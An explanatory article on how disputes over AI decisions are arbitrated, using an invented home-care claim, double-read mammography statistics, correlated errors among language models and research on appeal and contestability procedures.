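# How disputes over AI decisions are arbitrated, and how the arbitration is tested

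## What a disputed AI decision is and what an arbitration protocol contains

AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, which X-rays a doctor re-examines, which posts stay online and how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, and people often disagree with the results. A *disputed decision* is a decision or recommendation by an AI system that a person or another system rejects or contradicts. An *arbitration protocol* is the set of rules for resolving the dispute into one binding decision. Arbitration has a broader meaning here than in law, where two parties take their dispute to a private judge. Here, an arbiter can also be a third radiologist who breaks a tie between a colleague and an AI system, or an aircraft circuit that compares three sensors and discards the reading that differs from the other two.

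### One claim, from refusal to ruling

In an invented case, Ruth Hale is 79 and lives alone, and her insurer has paid for twenty hours of home care a week since she had a stroke. The insurer reviews such claims every year. This year it uses an AI system that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for need of care, and it pays only for claims that score above 50. Ruth's claim scores 43, so the system rejects it. She gets a letter that gives one reason, that she can move from bed to chair without help, and an address for objections.

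Her daughter objects on the sixth day. Her objection is the *trigger*, the event or threshold that sends a case to arbitration. Other protocols don't require an objection. For example, the insurer could have automatically sent every case with a score between 40 and 60 to a person.

The *interim rule* determines which decision applies until the dispute is settled. This insurer keeps the old care hours in place if the objection arrives within ten days, so the aide keeps coming. If the daughter had needed two weeks to write, Ruth would have had no help at home while she waited for the ruling.

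The *evidence* is whatever the parties may submit to the person who decides. The insurer hands over the data behind the score. The daughter sends the district nurse's notes, which record two falls since March and help with every move out of bed. Together, the two files show that somebody copied the bed-to-chair entry from a form completed before the stroke.

The *arbiter* is the person, panel, institution or system that settles the dispute, here a nurse, a physician and a lay member who had no part in the refusal. Their *decision rule*, which turns conflicting opinions into one result, is a simple majority. The physician would uphold the refusal because Ruth has improved since last year. The other two vote to *overrule* the system, which means replacing its decision with a different one. The panel rules on day 31, and the insurer has to comply. The *remedy* is what the winner gets. Many protocols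 would have granted only the twenty hours for another year, but Ruth also gets a corrected record and a review of other claims that rest on old forms.

Real home-care programmes have failed at different parts of the protocol. In Arkansas, a new algorithm substantially cut hours for nearly half of recipients, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 real disputes, or for most of them, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). The state argued unsuccessfully that recipients had to exhaust its own procedures before any court could hear them. In Idaho, recipients had trouble getting evidence because the state called its budget formula a trade secret and the publisher's copyright restricted access to the assessment material. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that the court ordered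 a plan that let recipients see the relevant parts and use them in their appeals. In Oregon, a court issued what amounts to an interim rule, an injunction that restored the earlier algorithm, according to *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025).

Stewart (2026) sorts such breakdowns into five types in *Beyond Explanation*: no reasons, reasons without evidence, evidence without a forum, a forum without standards, and standards without a remedy. These types closely match the parts of Ruth's case, except that none covers the interim rule. Stewart counts lack of evidence as the main obstacle in 126 of 168 legal cases. But that count covers only people who reached a court or a regulator, and someone who never receives a reason for a refusal may never file anything.

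### Three kinds of dispute

Ruth's dispute is between an affected person and a system. It would have been between a professional and a system if, earlier, a nurse at the insurer had seen the 43 on her screen and not believed it. If the hospital's discharge software had recommended thirty hours, two systems would have contradicted each other before anyone had opened the file. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders in the United States, draws on earlier work that sorts disputes by who contests, what they contest and when. Whoever writes a protocol also needs to know how much time there is, whom a mistake would harm, and whether anyone will ever learn the truth.

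When a professional disagrees with a system, there are usually minutes or days to resolve the dispute, and a wrong answer harms a patient or claimant who may never hear that there was a disagreement. Medicine has a great advantage because the correct answer often becomes known later, when a biopsy comes back or a tumour appears before the next screening round. The particular danger is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which prevents disputes from being raised at all.

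An affected person's dispute is slower, taking anywhere from weeks to many years. The person who complains also bears the harm, and generally knows less about the decision than the organisation that made it. Worse, nobody may ever learn whether the decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that these decisions depend on properties that are hard or impossible to measure directly, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan. A bank that refuses the loan never finds out. If Ruth keeps her aide and does not fall, nobody can tell whether she would have fallen without one.

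When two systems in a vehicle disagree, there may be only milliseconds to resolve the conflict. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can challenge a decision in real time when a system acts faster than humans can react, as trading bots do. Engineers therefore settle the dispute in advance, when they write the decision rule, and passengers live with the outcome. It usually becomes clear quickly which system was right, for example whether an obstacle was really there. Other conflicts between systems can be resolved more slowly. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes a second automated system, outside the organisation, through which every decision passes. If the two systems disagree, the case goes to a human reviewer or an automated procedure. When insurance claims are checked this way, there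 is no such time pressure, but nobody may ever find out which system was right.

### Different names for the same parts

There is no common standard for arbitrating AI decisions. A 2021 article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, observed that many AI guidelines mention a right to challenge decisions but offer little detail on the process. When Australia's government consulted on its AI ethics framework in 2019, respondents asked who could contest a decision, what they could contest and how a review should run. In 2025, Moreira and colleagues still found no widely accepted definition to build on. Each field has mostly kept its pre-AI procedures and its own terms for them.

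| Part | Medical screening | Insurance | Online platforms | Control engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Discordant reading | Appeal against a denial | Appeal or user report | Miscompare, detected fault |
| Evidence | Images, earlier scans | Claim file, medical records | The post and its context | Sensor data |
| Interim rule | No result until arbitration | Continued benefits | Content stays down or stays up | Fallback, safe state |
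| Arbiter | Third reader, consensus panel | Medical director, external reviewer | Moderator, oversight board | Voter, human operator |
| Decision rule | Third reading, consensus | Uphold or overturn | Uphold or reverse | Majority vote, middle value |
| Remedy | Recall for tests, or all-clear | Payment | Reinstatement | Reset, handover of control |

The terms used for disputing AI decisions can be misleading. In a cockpit, an "override" means a pilot takes control, but in a hospital's prescribing software it often means a doctor has clicked past a warning. An "appeal" always comes from someone affected by the decision, so a radiologist who rejects a machine's reading is not appealing it.

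### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the insurer could find out, for 1,000 claims, who really needs care. Say that 400 people do and 600 do not, and call need of care the positive result. *Sensitivity* is the share of true positive cases that the system calls positive, and *specificity* the share of true negative cases that it calls negative. Both depend on the *operating point*, the score above which the system calls a case positive. With invented counts:

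| Operating point | Result | Needs care (400) | Does not need care (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Granted | 340 | 60 |
| 50 | Refused | 60 | 540 |
| 40 | Granted | 380 | 120 |
| 40 | Refused | 20 | 480 |

At a threshold of 50, the model's sensitivity is 340/400, or 85%, and its specificity is 540/600, or 90%. At a threshold of 40, the same model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and Ruth's score of 43 would have passed.

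If all 600 people refused at 50 appeal to an arbiter who is right nine times in ten, whether or not the person needs the care, she restores care to 54 of the 60 who need it. She also reverses 54 of the 540 correct refusals, and each of those reversals is a *wrongful overrule*. Her *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that she reverses, is 108 in 600, or 18%, and half of her reversals are mistakes. The 60 claims that the system wrongly granted never reach her, because nobody appeals against being granted care they did not need. The total number of wrong decisions across the 1,000 claims is still 120, the same as before the appeals. But 6 people now go without care they need, down from 60, and the insurer pays for 114 claims it need not, up from 60. Most people would call that an improvement, but they would be judging which mistake is worse, and accuracy figures don't measure that.

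### Contestability

A system or process has *contestability* if people can challenge its decisions and get them changed. This differs from *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. Recourse would tell Ruth what has to change before she can score above 50, while contestability lets her argue that her score of 43 was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues give this a formal shape. In Ruth's terms, let *y* be 1 if she truly needs care and 0 if she does not. Let *x* be the true facts that the system takes into account and *x̃* the same facts as the insurer recorded them. The true probability of need given those facts is *p*, the model's estimate is *p̂*, and the operating point is *τ*. Three decisions can then come apart:

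- the normatively correct decision is simply *y*: care for those who need it;
- the epistemically correct decision grants care if *p(x)* > *τ*;
- the actual decision grants care if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*.

Ruth's out-of-date form made *x̃* differ from *x*. If the correct entry would have raised her score above 50, the refusal was epistemically incorrect, and she can contest it on that ground. A decision can also be wrong about a person when the record and the model are both faultless, and an insurer accepts some of these errors in advance when it sets a threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that a person refused through such an error has a stronger ground for reversal than Ruth does, provided that person can prove their need. They judge decision-makers by the decision-makers' own standards, so they don't address objections to the threshold itself or to having a machine score frail people at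 all. In Pi and colleagues' cases, complaints that began with one bad decision typically grew into objections of that sort.

A second disagreement is over whether contestability consists of information or of procedure. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as providing enough information to serve as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. By that definition, Ruth's refusal is contestable once she has the data behind her score, even if no one at the insurer will read her challenge. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also requires a visible way to challenge the decision, a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and an explanation and remedy at the end. The procedural view seems right for arbitration, because a challenger's information has no effect until somebody has a duty to consider it.

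### The framework of Alfrink and colleagues

Alfrink and colleagues tried to turn contestability into something designers could build. They read nineteen sources, mostly from law, ethics and computer science, and identified five system features and six development practices.

Among the features, *built-in safeguards*, such as the outside second system, limit what a system can do by itself. *Interactive control* lets people who work with the system correct an output, or at least add context that the data lack. *Explanations* should cover the organisational and legal setting as well as the model, and should include a reason to think the decision is a good one. Such explanations require records of the inputs, the model's state and the rules in force at the time. *Human review and intervention requests* are the appeal channel. The framework requires that reviewers have the authority to change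 the result and information beyond the system's own output, and that claimants have a real exchange with the reviewer and the chance to act as a group. *Tools for scrutiny*, mainly documentation, let outsiders examine the system as a whole.

The practices start before the system is built. *Ex-ante safeguards* include assessing impacts and deciding early what people may contest. In *agonistic development*, affected people argue with the developers over data and modelling choices. *Quality assurance during development* covers testing and feedback before release, and *quality assurance after deployment* means treating appeals and corrections as signs of error. *Risk mitigation* is mostly training for users. *Third-party oversight* gives regulators and civil society groups a permanent role.

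This would give Ruth's insurer triggers, evidence and a reviewer with real power, but no interim rule and little guidance on how a panel should combine its votes. Alfrink and colleagues argue that people need not agree on every decision if they agree on a procedure for settling disagreements, but they leave the procedure largely open. An earlier model by Lyons, Velloso and Miller has a similar gap. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises the model's steps as the decision, notice, explanation and a means of objecting, which triggers a review.

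Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their sample of papers was small, many of the papers included no tests, and they had not validated the framework in practice. The framework also assumes that people have time to intervene, so it probably does not apply to shared control of a self-driving vehicle.

Later critics objected to the point of view of such frameworks. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that they follow one system through its life cycle and put its designers at the centre. Designers count cancellation as failure, so the frameworks leave out the option of not using AI at all, which Ruth might well prefer. They also leave out informal challenges, such as whistleblowing, and include little observation of what happens once a system is in use. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) adds that research has mostly examined one system or one legal instrument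 at a time, whereas a claimant needs to know which of several instruments she can invoke. Even people close to regulation may not know this, as most of those interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) were familiar only with challenges in court.

To address this vagueness, Moreira and colleagues propose a score from 0 to 1, based on eight properties such as traceability, independent audit and ease of filing a challenge. An insurer could at least use it to see which channels it lacks. But the score comes from a self-assessment questionnaire, and the eight properties don't include the rate at which challenges succeed, although the paper's formal definition of contestability does.

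The evidence from Pi and colleagues suggests that the most serious omission is an operator who does not want to lose the dispute. Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and made no hiring decisions, but a court rejected this. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-profile cases, so their collection cannot show how often organisations behave this way. When they do, a remedy can take many years. Idaho's care recipients secured a court-mandated replacement for the budget formula in 2017, but in 2026, fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully put it into effect.

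## How conflicting judgments are detected and combined

Ruth Hale's dispute began because her daughter wrote a letter. When a professional and an AI system judge the same case, software can compare their results and send the case to an arbiter if they differ, so nobody has to raise the dispute. Breast cancer screening offers the best evidence on how this works. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram independently, so screening programmes had rules for settling disagreements before anyone considered having a machine do one of the readings.

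In a hypothetical screening round, 400 of 40,000 mammograms (1%) show cancer. A radiologist and an AI system each read every mammogram without seeing the other's result. Each has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and we assume for now that their mistakes are independent.

| | Cancer (400) | No cancer (39,600) |
|---|---|---|
| Both call it positive | 256 | 99 |
| They disagree | 128 | 3,762 |
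| Both call it negative | 16 | 35,739 |

The two readers disagree on 3,890 mammograms, or 9.7%. Only 128 of those show cancer, so an arbiter reviewing them sees about 29 healthy women for every one with cancer. Each reader is right about 95% of healthy women, but there are so many healthy women that errors on the other 5% cause most of the disagreements.

### What sends a case to arbitration

The simplest protocol sends every disagreement to arbitration, which here produces the 3,890 cases. Another sends every positive call, including those on which the readers agree, which adds 355 cases for a total of 4,245. The panel can then clear the 99 healthy women whom both readers flagged, but it can also dismiss some of the 256 cancers that both readers found independently. That risk is hard to justify for so few false alarms unless the panel is very good.

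When both sides give scores, a protocol can count a dispute only if the scores differ by a set amount. This avoids a problem with checking only whether both scores fall on the same side of an operating point. If that point is 50, a radiologist's 48 and a system's 52 count as a dispute although they are close, while 55 and 95 count as agreement. However, a large gap may only mean that one side tends to give higher scores.

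Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested a similar trigger on peer review. They split the reviewing of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had language models score each aspect for up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They then compared rules for choosing the few aspects on which to consult a human, aiming to predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that the paper's reviewers had given. The prediction was off by about 0.70 points with one model's scores alone, and by less than 0.50 with human judgments on all ten aspects. When humans were consulted on three aspects chosen by the best rule, the error was within 0.013 points of the error with all ten.

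The best rule for choosing aspects multiplies two quantities: how much the human judgment varies in ways the AI's score cannot predict, and how strongly that unpredicted part relates to the outcome. Choosing the aspects with the largest predicted gap between human and AI did much worse. With two aspects, the error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than under the best rule, and choosing at random raised it by about as much. If a system scores every paper one point too high, the gap is large everywhere, but subtracting one point corrects it as well as asking a human would.

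This evidence is limited. A language model extracted the "human" scores from old reviews, and no reviewer took part. The winning rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper (claims and evidence, originality, significance), so a fixed list would have done as well. It never chose ethics, because so few reviews discuss it, and Tan and colleagues recommend reserving such matters for humans whatever the rule selects. Still, anyone using a score gap as a trigger should first check that the two scales mean the same thing.

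With an alert, the radiologist reads the mammogram alone, and the software warns her only if she calls it normal and the system's score is high. In the invented round this happens 1,945 times, half as often as under the any-disagreement trigger, and 64 of those cases are cancers. The software gives no warning in the other half of the disagreements, where she suspects cancer and the system does not, so an alert can catch a missed cancer but cannot prevent a false alarm.

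### Combining two opinions

Write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the two readers' sensitivities and *c*₁ and *c*₂ for their specificities. If one positive call is enough for a positive result ("either suffices"):

- sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) = 0.96
- specificity = *c*₁ × *c*₂ = 0.9025

If a positive result needs both ("both must agree"):

- sensitivity = *s*₁ × *s*₂ = 0.64
- specificity = 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂) = 0.9975

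If an arbiter settles the disagreements, the agreed cases stand and the arbiter's own sensitivity *s*ₐ and specificity *c*ₐ apply to the rest:

- sensitivity = *s*₁*s*₂ + [*s*₁(1 − *s*₂) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₁)] × *s*ₐ
- specificity = *c*₁*c*₂ + [*c*₁(1 − *c*₂) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₁)] × *c*ₐ

If the arbiter has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on disputed cases, overall sensitivity is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.80 = 0.896 and overall specificity is 0.9025 + 0.095 × 0.90 = 0.988. The table also includes the alert, assuming the radiologist is as accurate as this arbiter when she reconsiders a case.

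| Decision rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 0.80 | 0.95 | 80 | 1,980 |
| Either suffices | 0.96 | 0.9025 | 16 | 3,861 |
| Both must agree | 0.64 | 0.9975 | 144 | 99 |
| Arbiter settles disagreements | 0.896 | 0.988 | 42 | 475 |
| Coin toss settles disagreements | 0.80 | 0.95 | 80 | 1,980 |
| Alert after a "normal" call | 0.928 | 0.945 | 29 | 2,168 |

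The first two combined rules reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. The arbiter is the only option in the table that clearly beats a single reader on both. If the arbiter tosses a coin, *s*ₐ is ½ and the formula reduces to (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2, the average of the two readers, which is the same as one reader alone when the two are equally good. The programme has then added a second reading, a third opinion and a delay without becoming more accurate. The arbiter improves accuracy only to the extent that it beats a coin toss on the cases where two competent readers disagreed.

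An arbiter has to find a larger share of the disputed cancers when one reader is more sensitive than the other. If the AI system's sensitivity were 0.90 and the radiologist's still 0.80, they would disagree on 26% of cancers, with the system alone detecting 18% and the radiologist alone detecting 8%. Always following the system would find about 69% of the disputed cancers, so an arbiter who finds fewer does worse than that rule.

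Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out the same protocol for overall accuracy, with a second human as the arbiter. If a human is right with probability *p*H and the machine with probability *p*M, and all their errors are independent, then:

- accuracy = *p*H*p*M + *p*H²(1 − *p*M) + (1 − *p*H)*p*M*p*H
- humans needed per case = 2 − [*p*H*p*M + (1 − *p*H)(1 − *p*M)]

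If the machine and each human have an accuracy of 0.8, the protocol's accuracy is 0.896 and it needs an average of 1.32 humans per case. A vote among three humans, in which the third votes only if the first two differ, is equally accurate but needs an average of 2.32. The protocol's main advantage is that it needs fewer humans. The formula also implies that, with human accuracy at 0.8, the protocol beats the machine alone only if the machine's accuracy is below about 0.94. Above that, the humans overturn the machine's correct decisions more often than they fix its errors.

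In this protocol, the AI's threshold affects how many humans must call a case positive for it to count as positive. If the threshold is so low that the AI calls every case positive, one human is enough. If it is so high that the AI calls every case negative, both humans must call the case positive. Economists call these arrangements polyarchy and hierarchy, respectively. Anyone who can adjust the threshold can therefore change the decision rule without changing the written procedure.

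### Shared errors and hard cases

In the example, 16 cancers never reach the arbiter because both readers missed them. The 99 healthy women whom both readers flagged do not reach the arbiter either, unless the protocol reviews agreed positives. An arbiter cannot correct a mistake on which the readers agree, so even a perfect one could not raise sensitivity above 0.96. That would be excellent, but it assumes the readers' mistakes are independent, which is almost never true.

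Suppose that half of the 400 cancers are obvious and every reader finds them, while the other half are subtle and each reader finds 60%. Each reader's sensitivity is still 0.80, but the number of cancers missed by both doubles to 32 because both readers struggle with the same images. Every disputed cancer is now a subtle one, so an arbiter with the same skill as the readers will find only 60% of them, although her overall sensitivity is 80%. Combined sensitivity drops from 0.896 to 0.824, hardly better than one reader's 0.80. The arbiter's figures in the formula have to come from disputed cases, because her overall record would overstate her accuracy on them.

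Copying causes a different problem. In one of Berger and colleagues' models, one party adopts the other's answer some of the time and otherwise judges independently. Suppose the radiologist sees the system's result first and adopts it in half of all cases, a plain case of automation bias. Disputes fall by half, from 3,890 to 1,945, but the number of cancers that both miss triples, from 16 to 48. A manager could easily take the drop in disputes as a sign that staff and software are getting used to each other.

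Berger and colleagues also tried the protocol on six existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and the prediction of criminal rearrest. In every dataset, people agreed with each other and with the machine more often than their accuracy alone would explain. In five of the six, people's judgments were more similar to each other's than to the machine's, which makes a machine useful as a second opinion. The protocol beat the three-person vote on all six datasets, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

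It was also less accurate than the machine alone in all six, so on these data accuracy is no reason to have a human break the tie. Berger and colleagues instead cite accountability, public trust and the fear that a system will fail in ways its test data don't cover. Those are decent reasons, but an organisation that adopts the protocol should know which of them it is accepting lower accuracy for. Unlike arbiters in live trials, the tiebreakers in these datasets also judged each case on its own, without being told of the dispute or shown both opinions.

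### Votes among AI models

If one second opinion helps, it seems that fifteen should help more. They do if their errors are independent, because then mistakes cancel out. If the correctness of any two voters has correlation *ρ*, then *N* voters are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, a formula that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) takes from older work on juries. At a correlation of 0.5, fifteen voters are worth fewer than two, and a million voters would still not be worth more than two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote, which stops shrinking at *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ* when each voter is right with probability *p*, and takes this as a reason to examine the models' reasoning instead of counting heads.

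*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on benchmark questions, using one collection of 349 models and another of 71, and found that models often gave the same wrong answer. The most extreme pair was a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Errors were more correlated among accurate models than among weak ones, so a more accurate second model may provide a less independent check.

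Newer models behave in much the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

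Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help seems too strong. The vote scored well above the fifteen models' average of roughly 0.75, though below the best model. An organisation that knows which of its models is best should use that model, but a vote is a reasonable choice for one that doesn't know. Some of the shared failures were also unavoidable, because a few questions relied on a document the models had not received or on rulings more recent than their training data.

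The same results look better if disagreement is used to flag questions for arbitration rather than to settle them. All fifteen models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so when they were unanimous, they were right at least 95% of the time. But they split on the other 205 questions, two-thirds of the total, and somebody would have to arbitrate those.

Voting works better on open-ended problems than on disputes with only two possible answers. A long calculation can go wrong in many ways, so the wrong answers are spread out while the correct ones match, and the most common answer can be correct even if most voters are wrong. When the dispute is over whether to recall a woman for further tests or pay a claim, every wrong vote is for the same answer.

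### The operating point and the workload in Norway

The number of disputes an arbiter has to settle depends heavily on the AI's operating point. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, estimated this for 122,969 examinations from two Norwegian breast centres, each read by two radiologists between 2009 and 2018. In Norway, each radiologist scores each breast from 1 to 5. A score of 2 or more from either radiologist counts as positive and sends the examination to arbitration, which is a consensus meeting of at least two radiologists.

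Larsen and colleagues then ran an AI system over the old images and simulated using it in place of the second radiologist. In one scenario, the system flagged 5.8% of examinations, the same share as the average radiologist. In another, they lowered its threshold so that it flagged 10.1%.

| Second reader | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist (what happened) | 10,790 (8.8%) | 3,896 | 752 |
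| AI flags 5.8% | 12,724 (10.4%) | 3,357 | 721 |
| AI flags 10.1% | 17,394 (14.2%) | 3,412 | 729 |

The consensus load rose by 18% in the first scenario, although the AI flagged no more examinations than a radiologist would, because its flags overlapped less with those of the other reader. The published rates imply that two radiologists both flagged about 2.8% of examinations, while the AI and a radiologist both flagged only about 1.2%. A more independent reader creates more disagreements, which helps catch errors but takes more meeting time.

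Lowering the operating point sent another 4,670 examinations to the meetings and added 8 cancers to the total, or one for every 584 extra discussions. The extra discussions also included 23 women whose cancer was found only later, between screening rounds. If the meetings had caught all of those cancers too, the rate would have been one for about every 150 extra discussions. The true rate is probably between these two figures, but we cannot tell where from old data.

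The recall figures need even more caution. Larsen and colleagues counted a woman as recalled only if the programme had actually recalled her, so the AI's additional flags could not add any recalls. This is why the table shows fewer recalls but more consensus meetings. However, they counted a cancer as found even when only the AI had flagged it, assuming that the consensus meeting would have agreed with the AI. About 9% of the 729 cancers depend on that assumption.

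They also tried the AI as a filter in front of the radiologists. If the system dismissed the half of examinations with the lowest scores and two radiologists read the rest, 7,955 examinations (6.5%) went to consensus and the programme found 735 cancers. This was slightly more cancers than in the scenario with 17,394 discussions, with fewer than half as many discussions. With a much stricter filter, under which radiologists read only the top tenth, consensus fell to 2.3%, but the number of cancers found fell to 653. A filter reduces the number of disputes partly because no radiologist sees the dismissed examinations, so nobody can disagree with the AI about them.

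### The alert in Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM followed an alert in everyday use, at twelve German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report what happened at each step. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software with the AI built in. For the 260,739 women for whom at least one of them did, the alert went through these stages:

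1. The system's score passed the alert threshold 3,959 times, or for 1.5% of the women (*triggered*).
2. In 2,233 of these cases the radiologist had called the mammogram normal, and the software displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area (*shown*). In the other 1,726, by the study's definitions, the radiologist already suspected something, so there was no dispute.
3. The radiologist changed her mind 1,077 times, or in 48% of the cases shown (*accepted*). Her new positive call opened a consensus conference with both readers and a head radiologist.
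4. The programme recalled 541 of these women for further tests.
5. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of them.

About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. These women accounted for 204 of the group's 1,679 cancers, roughly one in eight. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may overstate the effect. An accepted alert is defined only by the response of the radiologist who saw it, and the other reader may have flagged some of the same mammograms, which would have led to a conference anyway.

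Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues could not tell whether they were right. A rejection might have spared a healthy woman a biopsy or left a cancer undiagnosed. The researchers expected to learn more from two to three years of follow-up, which would give missed cancers time to appear. If 1% of the rejected alerts were cancers, radiologists would have missed cancer in about a dozen women.

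Under the protocol, at least two colleagues review the radiologist's decision if she accepts the alert. If she rejects it, she has settled a dispute she was part of, and the case goes no further unless the second reader objects. Sending rejected alerts to the conference as well would have roughly doubled the number of conferences caused by alerts, but it would also have tested the rejections immediately. The AI group already had about 32,000 conferences, so at most 1,156 more doesn't seem like a great burden.

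Disputes in the opposite direction were more common but led to a cancer diagnosis far less often. The software tagged 59% of the AI group's mammograms as normal, but 8,032 of these still went to a consensus conference because a radiologist suspected something. Those conferences led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer per 400 conferences, compared with about one per five accepted alerts. The difference is partly by design, since the developers tuned the alert to fire rarely and the "normal" tag to miss as few cancers as possible.

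Radiologists' habits make all these rates harder to interpret. Some preferred to read the "normal" pile with the AI software and then switch to another program for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a synchronised zoom for much of the study. The 48% acceptance rate therefore describes radiologists who had chosen to use the software for that examination, and might differ if everyone had to use it.

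### Authority that depends on divergence

All the rules so far compare two opinions on a single case. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, propose a rule that compares the human's and the AI's policies, meaning how often each has chosen each action in the same situation before. The rule gives authority to one or the other according to how far the policies diverge.

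They measure this with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For a human policy *P* and an AI policy *Q*,

*D* = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a policy's choices are. With logarithms to base 2, *D* runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. Two thresholds then divide up the authority:

- if *D* is at or below the lower threshold, the AI's action takes effect;
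- if *D* is at or above the upper threshold, the human's action takes effect;
- in between, chance decides, and the human's action takes effect with probability *D*.

In an invented example with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.51, both from the paper, a claims officer approves 90% of a certain kind of claim. If the AI approves 10% of these claims, *D* is 0.53 and the officer decides. If it approves 20%, *D* is 0.40 and there is a 40% chance that she decides. If it approves half, *D* is 0.15 and the AI decides.

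In that last case the two would reach different decisions on half of all claims, and the AI's decision would prevail every time. This is a serious weakness in a rule for settling disputes, because two parties with similar habits can still disagree on a particular case. The rule also ignores which side is more often right. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó call the arrangement "human arbitration" and say that the human retains final authority. They say the random draw in the middle range stands in for a real person's choice, which they could not know in advance. But under the rule as written, the human loses most of the draws whenever *D* is below one half.

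Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó have tested the rule only in simulation, with two states, two actions and a simulated human. The human and AI policies seldom converged in runs of 200 steps, but by 15,000 steps they coincided in most configurations, with practically zero divergence. The paper presents this as stable alignment between human and AI, but the learning rule makes it likely from the start. The simulated AI shifts towards whichever action has just taken effect, and the simulated human does the same whenever the divergence is below the lower threshold. Once the policies have merged, the divergence stays below that threshold and the AI takes every decision. The simulation didn't measure whether any of those decisions were correct.

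## How people affected by a decision appeal against it

Software can detect when two readers of a mammogram disagree, but a patient who disagrees with her insurer has to object, because nobody has recorded what she thinks of the decision. Few people do object. In 2024, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to cover treatment. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation.

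A complete appeal begins when the person learns of the decision and, ideally, that an AI system was involved. She files an objection, and the organisation reconsiders. If it upholds its decision, someone outside the organisation may review the case. If she wins, the organisation has to correct the decision, and if the same fault has hurt other people, it ought to correct the system as well. In an invented example, Ruth Hale gets nearly all of this within 31 days.

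### Learning that there is something to contest

*Challenging the Machine*, a Lawfare article by the organisers of a workshop on automated government decisions, says people cannot contest a decision without notice. The workshop brought together officials, technology companies and lawyers whose clients were fighting automated decisions about their benefits. According to the article, a notice must say that an automated process made all or part of the decision, and it must be clear enough for the person to understand and act on. The US Constitution already requires understandable notice of many government decisions, but claimants still get letters they cannot understand.

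Someone who doesn't know that software helped make a decision can still appeal, but she won't know what to look for. Ruth's daughter could have described her mother's falls without knowing about the software, but she would have had no reason to ask where it got its data.

Knowing that a computer made a decision may also make people more willing to object to it. RAND, an American research institute, presented 5,000 people with two hypothetical cases. In one, a very well-qualified applicant gets through the interviews but doesn't get the job. In the other, an unemployed worker applies for benefits, and the agency rejects the application and flags it as possible fraud. Some respondents read that a person had made the decision, and others read that a computer had.

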